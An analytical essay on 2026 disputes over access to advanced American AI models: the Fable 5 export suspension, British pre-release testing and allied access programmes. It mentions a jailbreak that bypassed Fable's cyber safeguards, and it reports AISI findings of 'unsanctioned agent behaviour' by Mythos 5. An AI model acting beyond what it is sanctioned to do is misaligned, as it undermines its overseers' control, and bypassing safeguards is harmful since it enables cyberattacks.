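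Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted its contract to bar the use of its models for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and in March it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept the company's models out of military work. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a limited group. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests, especially in cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 lacked some of these. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in the weeks before the release trying to break the safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios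 that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. At least five other companies also phoned officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

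The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without saying what it was. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to act and that the administration then reluctantly issued the order. Fortune (2026) also cites a Politico report that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

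The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use the models.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. The department had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Ordinary licence applications go to the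 State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said these letters do not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a regulation on exports that serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits the order poorly, since the order applied to all foreign citizens, including those of NATO members, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant.

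A larger doubt is whether a foreigner who questions a model and reads the answer has received an export at all. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user never sees the weights or the code. The Harvard essay notes that the department has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. It also notes that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The department could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained of foreign laboratories doing this.

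Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favorable to the government and calls its authority plausible. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build an attack tool might count. That would justify controlling some answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued.

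If using a model is an export, the American government can cut any allied country off from any American model overnight by writing privately to the company that owns it.

### What the government feared

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), and officials and advisers made the public case for the order. Sacks said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose this kind of threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Kessler said the government had assessed the risks itself and had not acted on a phone call.

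Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. As far as the company knew, the researchers had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had been shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the controls.

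The evidence outsiders have seen on the narrow technical question favours Anthropic, but the company chose who saw the report, and the government has published nothing. The government's general worry was more reasonable than its critics sometimes allowed. Anthropic had said that a model of this class was too dangerous for the public, and Fable was such a model with safeguards added. Anyone who believed the company had reason to be alarmed by a hole in the safeguards, at least until someone had measured how serious it was.

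A ban by nationality was a strange response to a jailbreak, because a bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one. It makes more sense as a response to the other worry, that Mythos was spreading to foreign organisations that Washington had not vetted. Reuters, in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), describes the administration's concern as misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern. Axios notes that Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. The order added a ban on all other foreigners, including allies and foreigners living in the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the controls on that last group "just absurd", according to the law firm Steptoe.

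### Evian, the June letter and the end of the controls

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, France, on Monday 15 June, several delegations discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and one said the partners could be countries or companies. Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss 'Trusted Partners' Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*, which carried the Reuters report, adds that the European Union was seeking access to Mythos to study its implications.

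On Wednesday the leaders held a round table with business executives. Amodei sat next to the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and Sam Altman of OpenAI sat next to Donald Trump. Amodei reportedly urged the others not to "splinter" over AI regulation.

The phrase "trusted partners" reappeared on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that some of them could now have Mythos 5. He listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies in an annex. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5, and that European officials and other allies were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

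OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, the same day, but only to a small group of vetted partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. It said it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. AFP reported that the release was confined to the United States (Digital Journal, 2026). No export order for the model became public.

By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Anthropic, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never publicly explained why it had imposed the controls. Under the terms in Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

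### What allies were asked and what they got

There is no sign that Washington consulted any ally before the order. Axios, and separately Herrera and Nolan, traced the calls of 11 and 12 June in detail, and the participants were officials, Anthropic and other companies. The State Department, which would normally speak for allied interests, also had no formal role. When asked during the G7 summit, a White House official said that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", but that does not mean the team used it before the order. British testers knew the model well from examining its safeguards before a release, but nobody has reported that Washington asked for their opinion about withdrawing it.

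Three days afterwards, allied representatives got a hearing from Lutnick at a dinner. Allies also got Fable 5 back, on the same day and terms as every other customer, through an agreement that Anthropic negotiated for itself. The talks on trusted partners may have helped, but the annex of 26 June listed American institutions, and the July terms reserved Mythos 5 for such institutions. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals, power companies and water suppliers. Allies who had wanted the stronger model were therefore worse off under the settlement than under the arrangement that Anthropic and the government had worked out in the spring.

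### A government that had to act through a company

A president who orders nuclear use commands the people who carry it out. In June 2026, by contrast, the government first had to ask Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it altogether, and the company refused. Officials then needed a law that could compel the company. They chose an export law, which let them forbid Anthropic to serve foreigners, a different measure from the ones they had requested.

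CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown, so the result depended on how Anthropic chose to comply. Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could perhaps have kept the models running for a few American agencies and firms that could vouch for their staff, which is roughly what the June annex allowed. But nobody could have arranged that in an evening, and a mistake could have meant prosecution. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks in passing that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Whatever the motives, Americans lost a service that their government had not forbidden them to use, whereas an air force told to remove its bombs from one country can leave them in the others.

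Anthropic also disagreed publicly within hours. Unlike soldiers carrying out an order, it then negotiated for more than two weeks over what it would do in exchange for relief.

All this would weaken an American promise to consult. If Washington had promised allies prior consultation on export orders, they would have had a say in Lutnick's letter. They would have had no say in the general shutdown, which was Anthropic's decision. Nor would they have had a say in which foreign organisations received Mythos, since Anthropic chose them first and the government approved or regretted the choice later. An ally would need one promise from the government and another from each company, and a company's promise would offer little protection once the government had ordered otherwise.

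The order had wider effects because the models were sold as a service. Anthropic described a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The National Law Review warned businesses that Fable 5 might be running inside their sales software or code systems without their knowledge, especially if these switched automatically to the newest model. Fable had been public for only three days, so few users can have depended on it heavily, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Organisations that used Mythos for defence had more to lose. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss of the two models had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Losing a nuclear guarantee may make an ally less safe in a future war, but it does not immediately disrupt the ally's hospitals and banks.

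Foreign users also had an advocate of sorts in Anthropic, which had commercial reasons to restore their access. The company was worth $965 billion at its latest funding round, had filed to sell shares to the public and wanted its customers back. Its head of international business told reporters in Seoul that the models would return within days. But Anthropic's interests differed from the allies'. It needed a quick settlement, and the one it accepted left Mythos 5 in American hands.

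Private ownership may restrain Washington less in future. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 after only a request, two weeks after it saw what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. One person familiar with the order called it a licensing regime in all but name. If a government can get its way by asking, it has something close to control, at least over decisions as large as a release, without the duties of owning the system.

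### An arbitrary precedent or a necessary precaution

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* is the fullest statement of the case against the order. On 2 June Trump told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 by private letter, although it had a testing agreement with the company. Export controls normally target a particular end use, such as building a weapon, but this order cut a whole class of people off from an entire service. The government published neither its criteria nor its evidence, so other developers could not tell what would get their own models suspended.

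The administration defended the order partly by its results, and a Commerce Department spokesman pointed out that it had settled the matter in two weeks. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security, though he expected further rules on releases and cited the June executive order as the framework. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but his denial is harder to accept because the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, greeted the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

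The best argument for a power of this kind is speed. If a bypass really did give anyone with an account a weapon, a government that had to publish a rule and wait for comments would act too late. The Atlantic Council's proposals would mostly allow fast action. They would require the executive to write down its finding of broad and continuing harm before it suspends a model, send the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order lapse after 30 days unless there is new evidence. Officials could still have acted on 12 June under these rules, though they would probably have found it hard to show continuing harm. Even Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent law. The order was defensible as a precaution for a few days while specialists checked the Amazon report, but it is much harder to defend as an unexplained ban that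 lasted until July.

### Time to ask

Allies could be consulted on AI decisions made at a single point in time, such as withdrawing access, and in June American officials had time to ask them. About a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter, and the National Security Agency had been arguing for controls for longer than that. On the Friday, officials spoke with Anthropic repeatedly but did not call London, a situation Douglas-Home and Heath would have recognised.

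Allied governments could have discussed who would be exempt, and for how long, without delaying the withdrawal. If every hour counted and allied capitals leak, as an official might argue, that was a reason not to let allies hold it up, but it could have gone ahead while they talked. The government already had a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that it had approved for Mythos weeks earlier, and the June annex shows that the department could exempt named organisations from the licence requirement. Allied governments were well placed to vouch for the hospitals and power companies on the list of 111, or to respond to the suspicion about the South Korean firm.

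Consulting allies after the act is also more useful here than in the nuclear case, because a suspension can be undone. Lutnick decided separately to readmit some users on 26 June and the rest around 1 July, and no emergency justified haste in either decision. If orders lapsed after 30 days, as the Atlantic Council suggests, each renewal would be a natural time to ask allies for their views. The Council's proposals include developers, courts and Congress but not allies, who could easily be added.

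Any such promise to consult would have to cover requests as well as orders. No export letter kept GPT-5.6 inside the United States, so a duty to consult before sending one would not have helped a European hospital waiting for the model. The executive order of 2 June creates another occasion for consultation. Under the order, companies may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, and allied governments could propose names before the list is final.

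Washington had no obligation to do any of this in June, and it is not clear that allies could have insisted. They do supply things the American AI industry needs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and argues that this mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. It also advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because Washington would retaliate. Britain had leverage in 1962 because the Americans wanted it to call up its reservists, whereas in June 2026 they were not asking the allies for anything.

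## British testing of American models, withheld and restored in autumn 2026

With Anthropic's consent, British testers examined Fable 5 before its release in June. NATO's nuclear arrangements include nothing similar, because non-nuclear allies in the Nuclear Planning Group learn about American weapons from American officials. This kind of access proved easy to lose in September 2026, when Anthropic released a new model without showing it to the British testers, and the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from them until American agencies had finished their own tests.

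### What the testers get and whom they tell

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government, does the testing. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with the task of testing new frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes voluntary agreements under which developers let the institute use models before deployment. The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in February 2025 that the government would make the agreements mandatory and that he was confident Donald Trump would not object, as Transformer's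 *The AI Security era has begun* reported at the time. By November 2026 the government had not done so.

For its tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute gets a non-public version of the model with the safeguards switched off, which shows what someone could do after getting past them. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in within about five hours, although the testers had expected the exercise to take months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

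The institute has no legal right to a minimum period with a model, though it had some weeks with Fable 5. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* describes the voluntary American scheme that Trump ordered in June, which was to start 30 days before a wider release. OpenAI's executives said later that month that no such process existed yet. The 30 days were for American officials, and allies had no claim to any of them.

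The institute reports its findings first to the developer, which can then fix the weaknesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament that the institute also recommends ways to reduce risks. In an April answer, republished on the same site as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, saw the December results before the public did. The institute's public reports give data and avoid telling ministers what to do, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* noted of its first survey of trends in 2025. Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to the institute's director,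 Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

The institute cannot delay a release. OpenAI had been selling GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks when the British results came out. The company replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version, and that the released product had stricter safeguards and required extra vetting for wider access. The testing may have contributed to those safeguards, but neither side has shown that it did. Ministers cannot delay a release either. In a speech on 12 October, quoted in Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), Narayan could only ask companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control.

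### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with looser safeguards than its public models have. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to admit more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. The following week the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the British institute. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, it was the first Anthropic model the institute had not tested before release.

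De Zoete confirmed the exclusion in a letter to Byrne. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, which came in the same week as Mythos 5.1's.

The reason for the exclusion is much less certain. Anthropic declined to comment and, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, gave the institute no explanation. An unnamed British government source told the Financial Times, as recounted in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, that national security officials feared losing sight of the most capable models and that some officials suspected Anthropic of acting at Washington's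 request. Nobody had confirmed the suspicion. The Cabinet Office had reportedly already ordered an urgent assessment in August of the risk of losing access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models.

The suspicion was reasonable, because CNBC had reported in August, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners they gave access to their most capable models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC's sources were right, Anthropic may not have been free to give Mythos 5.1 to a foreign institute, even if it wanted to.

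On 24 September, two days after Burnham met Trump at the United Nations, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Both of Politico's sources, a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, were anonymous, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* points out. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

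Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Politico judged from the handling of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. OpenAI's response is less clear. ITPro took the request to cover the new models both companies had released on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

The senior official told Politico that the aim was to make American systems secure before partners got the models, and that this had been American policy with every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the British tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had gone first on those occasions too. If they had, the request only set the order of testing. But the order matters a good deal if a company has already chosen its release date, because the second tester gets only the days the first one leaves, and with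 Mythos 5.1 the British got none.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Reuters' summary, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), American developers could again give Britain early access without running afoul of the Trump administration. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The Telegraph credited the reversal to Narayan's lobbying, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

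Narayan confirmed the outcome the next day in a speech at Imperial College London. He said Britain had been working with the American government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited the talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost anything. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the reported request did not mention Google. He did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

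Better evidence that access had returned came in December, when OpenAI said that the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. There is no comparable statement about Anthropic's most restricted models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that Britain got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Britain's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 began no later than 1 September, so that gap lasted at least 40 days. LBC reports as fact that the White House request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, given what Anthropic said about coordinating with the government, but the British officials who talked to the Financial Times only suspected it.

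Narayan, asked how long the arrangement would last, told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Less than two weeks later the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money pays for staff and computers, but an American company and the American government can still decide whether the institute gets a new model to test.

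### Knowledge without a vote

As a form of consultation, pre-release testing has the advantage of letting an ally learn from its own experiments what a model can do, while there is still time to prepare. Drawing on Britain's December results, the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned that some British business networks might now be at risk and told organisations to disconnect whatever did not need to be online. Britain would have found it harder to judge how urgent this was if it had relied on the developer's own account.

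But nobody asks the institute whether the company should release the model. The Athens promise at least concerned allies' views on using nuclear weapons, whereas developers ask the British testers only to find faults. Their findings can lead to repairs, but have little bearing on who should get the model and on what terms, which is what mattered to allies in June. The institute's job is to supply evidence, so it would be odd for its engineers to negotiate on behalf of British hospitals.

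The institute's findings can still give it some influence over safety, because a company that ignored a clear warning from a respected government tester and then had an accident would have to answer to its customers and possibly to a court. That influence depends on the institute's willingness to publish unwelcome findings about companies whose goodwill it needs for access to their next models. So far it seems willing. Not long before the quarrel over Mythos 5.1 became public, it published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. There is no evidence that this caused the exclusion, but a more timid institute might still conclude that publishing such findings risks its access.

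Making the agreements mandatory, as Kyle intended, would solve only part of the problem. A British law could require a company to submit a model before selling it in Britain. If the US government had told the company not to share the model, the company could obey both governments only by staying out of the British market. Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 in Britain, so such a law would not have applied to it.

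The American request had some justification. Without its safeguards, a model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous to American networks too, and it makes sense to repair those before showing the model to anyone else, even a close ally. The delay helps only to the extent that Americans make repairs in the meantime. It also makes the ally wait behind a much weaker tester. The American counterpart of the British institute, a division of the Commerce Department, made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center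 for AI Safety* (2026). The article also cites two unnamed former officials as saying that the White House had recently asked the division's staff to report informally to a White House office.

If that division were the only government tester, allies would know only what the White House chose to tell them. Letting allies test at the same time would avoid this and do little harm to American security, at least for models that are not exceptionally good at hacking. The American and British governments agreed in 2024 to develop a common approach and hold at least one joint exercise, according to IET's *US and UK sign landmark agreement to improve safety of AI*, although they planned that exercise for a publicly available model.

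### A place inside the company

Pre-release testing also misses most of the time a model is in use. The company may use the model internally before any outsider sees it, and can change the safeguards afterwards. An evaluator working inside the company could observe both. On 12 September Amodei proposed embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise guaranteed a place for an allied government, and "third-party" may well mean independent organisations rather than government bodies.

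The British institute would be a strong candidate on technical grounds. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use its testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that it could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Its staff would also be more useful to Britain than a private evaluator, who might have to promise the company confidentiality, because the right to report home matters as much to an ally as the desk.

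The US government would be the main obstacle to embedding British officials in American AI companies. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so a British official working in its offices would have lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. An embedded official would also see far more than a tester does, including unreleased models and perhaps training methods. American officials who hesitated to let Britain test a finished model would be unlikely to welcome that. The companies would have doubts too. Narayan wants Britain to develop more AI technology itself, so a company might reasonably wonder whether the evaluator's employer was also helping a competitor.

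A joint team with the American testers, patterned on NORAD, looks more attainable. British staff would need American permission only once, when they joined. To keep a model from them after that, Washington would have to remove them openly, which is harder than quietly asking a company to withhold it. They would probably have to accept American rules on publication, a serious drawback now that the American division has stopped publishing. They also would not necessarily be able to halt anything, whereas the European overseers of American searches in private payment records can halt those searches. That would depend on what the company and Washington had agreed to when the British staff joined.

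## NATO and allied governments as customers of American AI companies

The British testers wanted new American models to examine them, but most other allied governments want them for practical work, mainly finding weaknesses in their own software before an attacker does. These governments get the models by joining a programme that an American company runs. The company picks the members and sets the conditions, and Washington can object to its choices. The most important programmes in 2026 were Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak.

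### Admission to Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to Mythos. Members could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to the project. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the American and British governments were at first the only governments with access, alongside around 50 mainly American organisations. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies but did not let them use the model.

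European banks soon noticed that some American competitors had access to Mythos and they did not. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reported in April that Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, had called for all institutions to get it, partly to keep competition fair. Anthropic then proposed giving access to about 70 more companies, for a total of around 120. The White House opposed this, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to worries about security and computing capacity.

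In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had denied European Union (EU) regulators access to Mythos and that OpenAI had offered the EU its latest model. Three Japanese banks reportedly joined Glasswing after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister.

By June the White House had dropped its objection or Anthropic had found a way to expand despite it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 2 June, announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. The company said it had spent several weeks working with existing members, the security industry and the American government. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

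Anthropic did not name the countries. According to Information Age, the Financial Times listed France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea among them and reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also join. On 10 June the telecommunications company BT became the first British firm to join publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*).

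The export order came two days later, and the settlement that ended it reserved Mythos 5 for American organisations, so the EU had to negotiate again. On 10 September an EU spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) slightly overstated the EU's access, because Mythos 5.1 was out by then and ENISA had the previous version.

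### Daybreak and NATO's 300 billion tokens

OpenAI announced on 17 November, at a NATO technology conference in Izmir, that the alliance was using Daybreak, according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. Daybreak gives vetted defenders access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models for authorised work, such as reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity and testing repairs. The customer is the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which provides the models to NATO's core institutions. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion "raw input and output tokens" a month.

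A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Companies usually charge for each token the customer sends or the model produces. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word. At that average, 300 billion tokens a month is about 225 billion words, or more than 100,000 tokens a second. The amount of distinct text is probably much smaller, because a model rereads the same material during a long task, and "up to" suggests a peak rather than an average, but even so, nobody could consult ministers about use on this scale.

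The service seems to be useful. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and CERT Polska, a Polish cybersecurity team, found six in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. ENISA and its sister team CERT-EU also reviewed 27 software projects with models from several companies. The software's maintainers confirmed that 95 per cent of the 88 potential issues they assessed were genuine, a high rate that excludes any issues they did not assess.

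OpenAI did not announce a price. Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, said that experience with the models would help it control costs, compare competing products and decide what to buy, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). His mention of costs suggests NATO pays or expects to pay. If OpenAI charged, for illustration, an average of ten dollars per million tokens, the busiest month, at 300 billion tokens, would cost NATO $3 million.

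NATO's money would be a small sum for OpenAI. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (OpenAI, 2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, the sum is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants customers to use within six months, first in the United States and then in partner countries. OpenAI is probably giving this much away to win future customers and a good reputation, and it may value being associated with NATO more than the revenue.

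### How each side comes to need the other

A company that builds frontier models needs a lot of revenue. Income from one generation of models helps pay for the next, according to Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for "middle powers", countries with some economic weight but no frontier developer of their own. OpenAI was reportedly preparing, like Anthropic, to sell shares to the public, so both had investors to impress. A developer that lost its customers in Europe, Japan and South Korea would have less to spend than a rival that kept them.

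The customer's dependence builds up gradually, as staff learn one supplier's tools, write procedures around them and lose the habit of working any other way. Finding software flaws creates less dependence than most uses, because a repaired flaw stays repaired if the service stops. But new software brings new flaws and attackers get better models, so a defender who loses access will fall behind. If a model monitors a network day and night, the customer loses that monitoring as soon as the service stops.

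In mid-2026 most European companies did not yet use AI intensively. A European Central Bank study, summarised in PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* (2026), found that 70 per cent of the euro-area firms surveyed used AI but only 7 per cent used it intensively.

An agency that asks a model to look for flaws in its code also shows the supplier where the agency is vulnerable. An American company could accumulate detailed knowledge of the weaknesses in allied networks, depending on what it stores and for how long.

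Once an ally depends on the service, Washington can interrupt it. The June order did this openly, but Washington can also do it less visibly by citing a shortage. Leicht compares the exporters to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. The computing power that serves a foreign customer can also serve a domestic one or train a new model, and an exporter can always cite some constraint that the contract does not cover. Customers cannot stockpile the service as they can oil. The White House was already treating access as something to ration in April, when it cited computing capacity in its objection to new Glasswing members.

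Allies can apply pressure by buying from someone else, making access to their market conditional on rules, or restricting the chip-making equipment that American industry needs. But each of these also hurts the ally that uses it. An ally that stops buying loses the service, and one that demands too much as a regulator may see the company release its best model elsewhere. If an ally restricts equipment, the American government can retaliate, and Brookings points out that American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment that foreign firms build with American technology.

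### Hosting warheads and buying a service

NATO allies host American nuclear weapons, as Italy does at Ghedi, but do not buy them. They also do not rely on the weapons, as they might on AI, to run hospitals or check software. A host has influence because the United States needs its territory, its base and in some cases its pilots. An AI customer supplies money and perhaps prestige, which many other customers can also supply.

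Some host countries do buy American aircraft to carry the bombs, and the arms trade is a better guide to how the United States treats allied customers. According to Chatham House's *Tensions between the US and Europe loom large over NATO summit* (2026), American officials reportedly warned several allies privately, including Britain, Poland, Lithuania, Estonia and Germany, that their orders from American arms makers would probably arrive late because Washington wanted to refill its own stocks first after the Iran war. Arms buyers at least keep the weapons already delivered, whereas a company can switch off an AI service for everyone in an evening.

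### What allies achieved as customers

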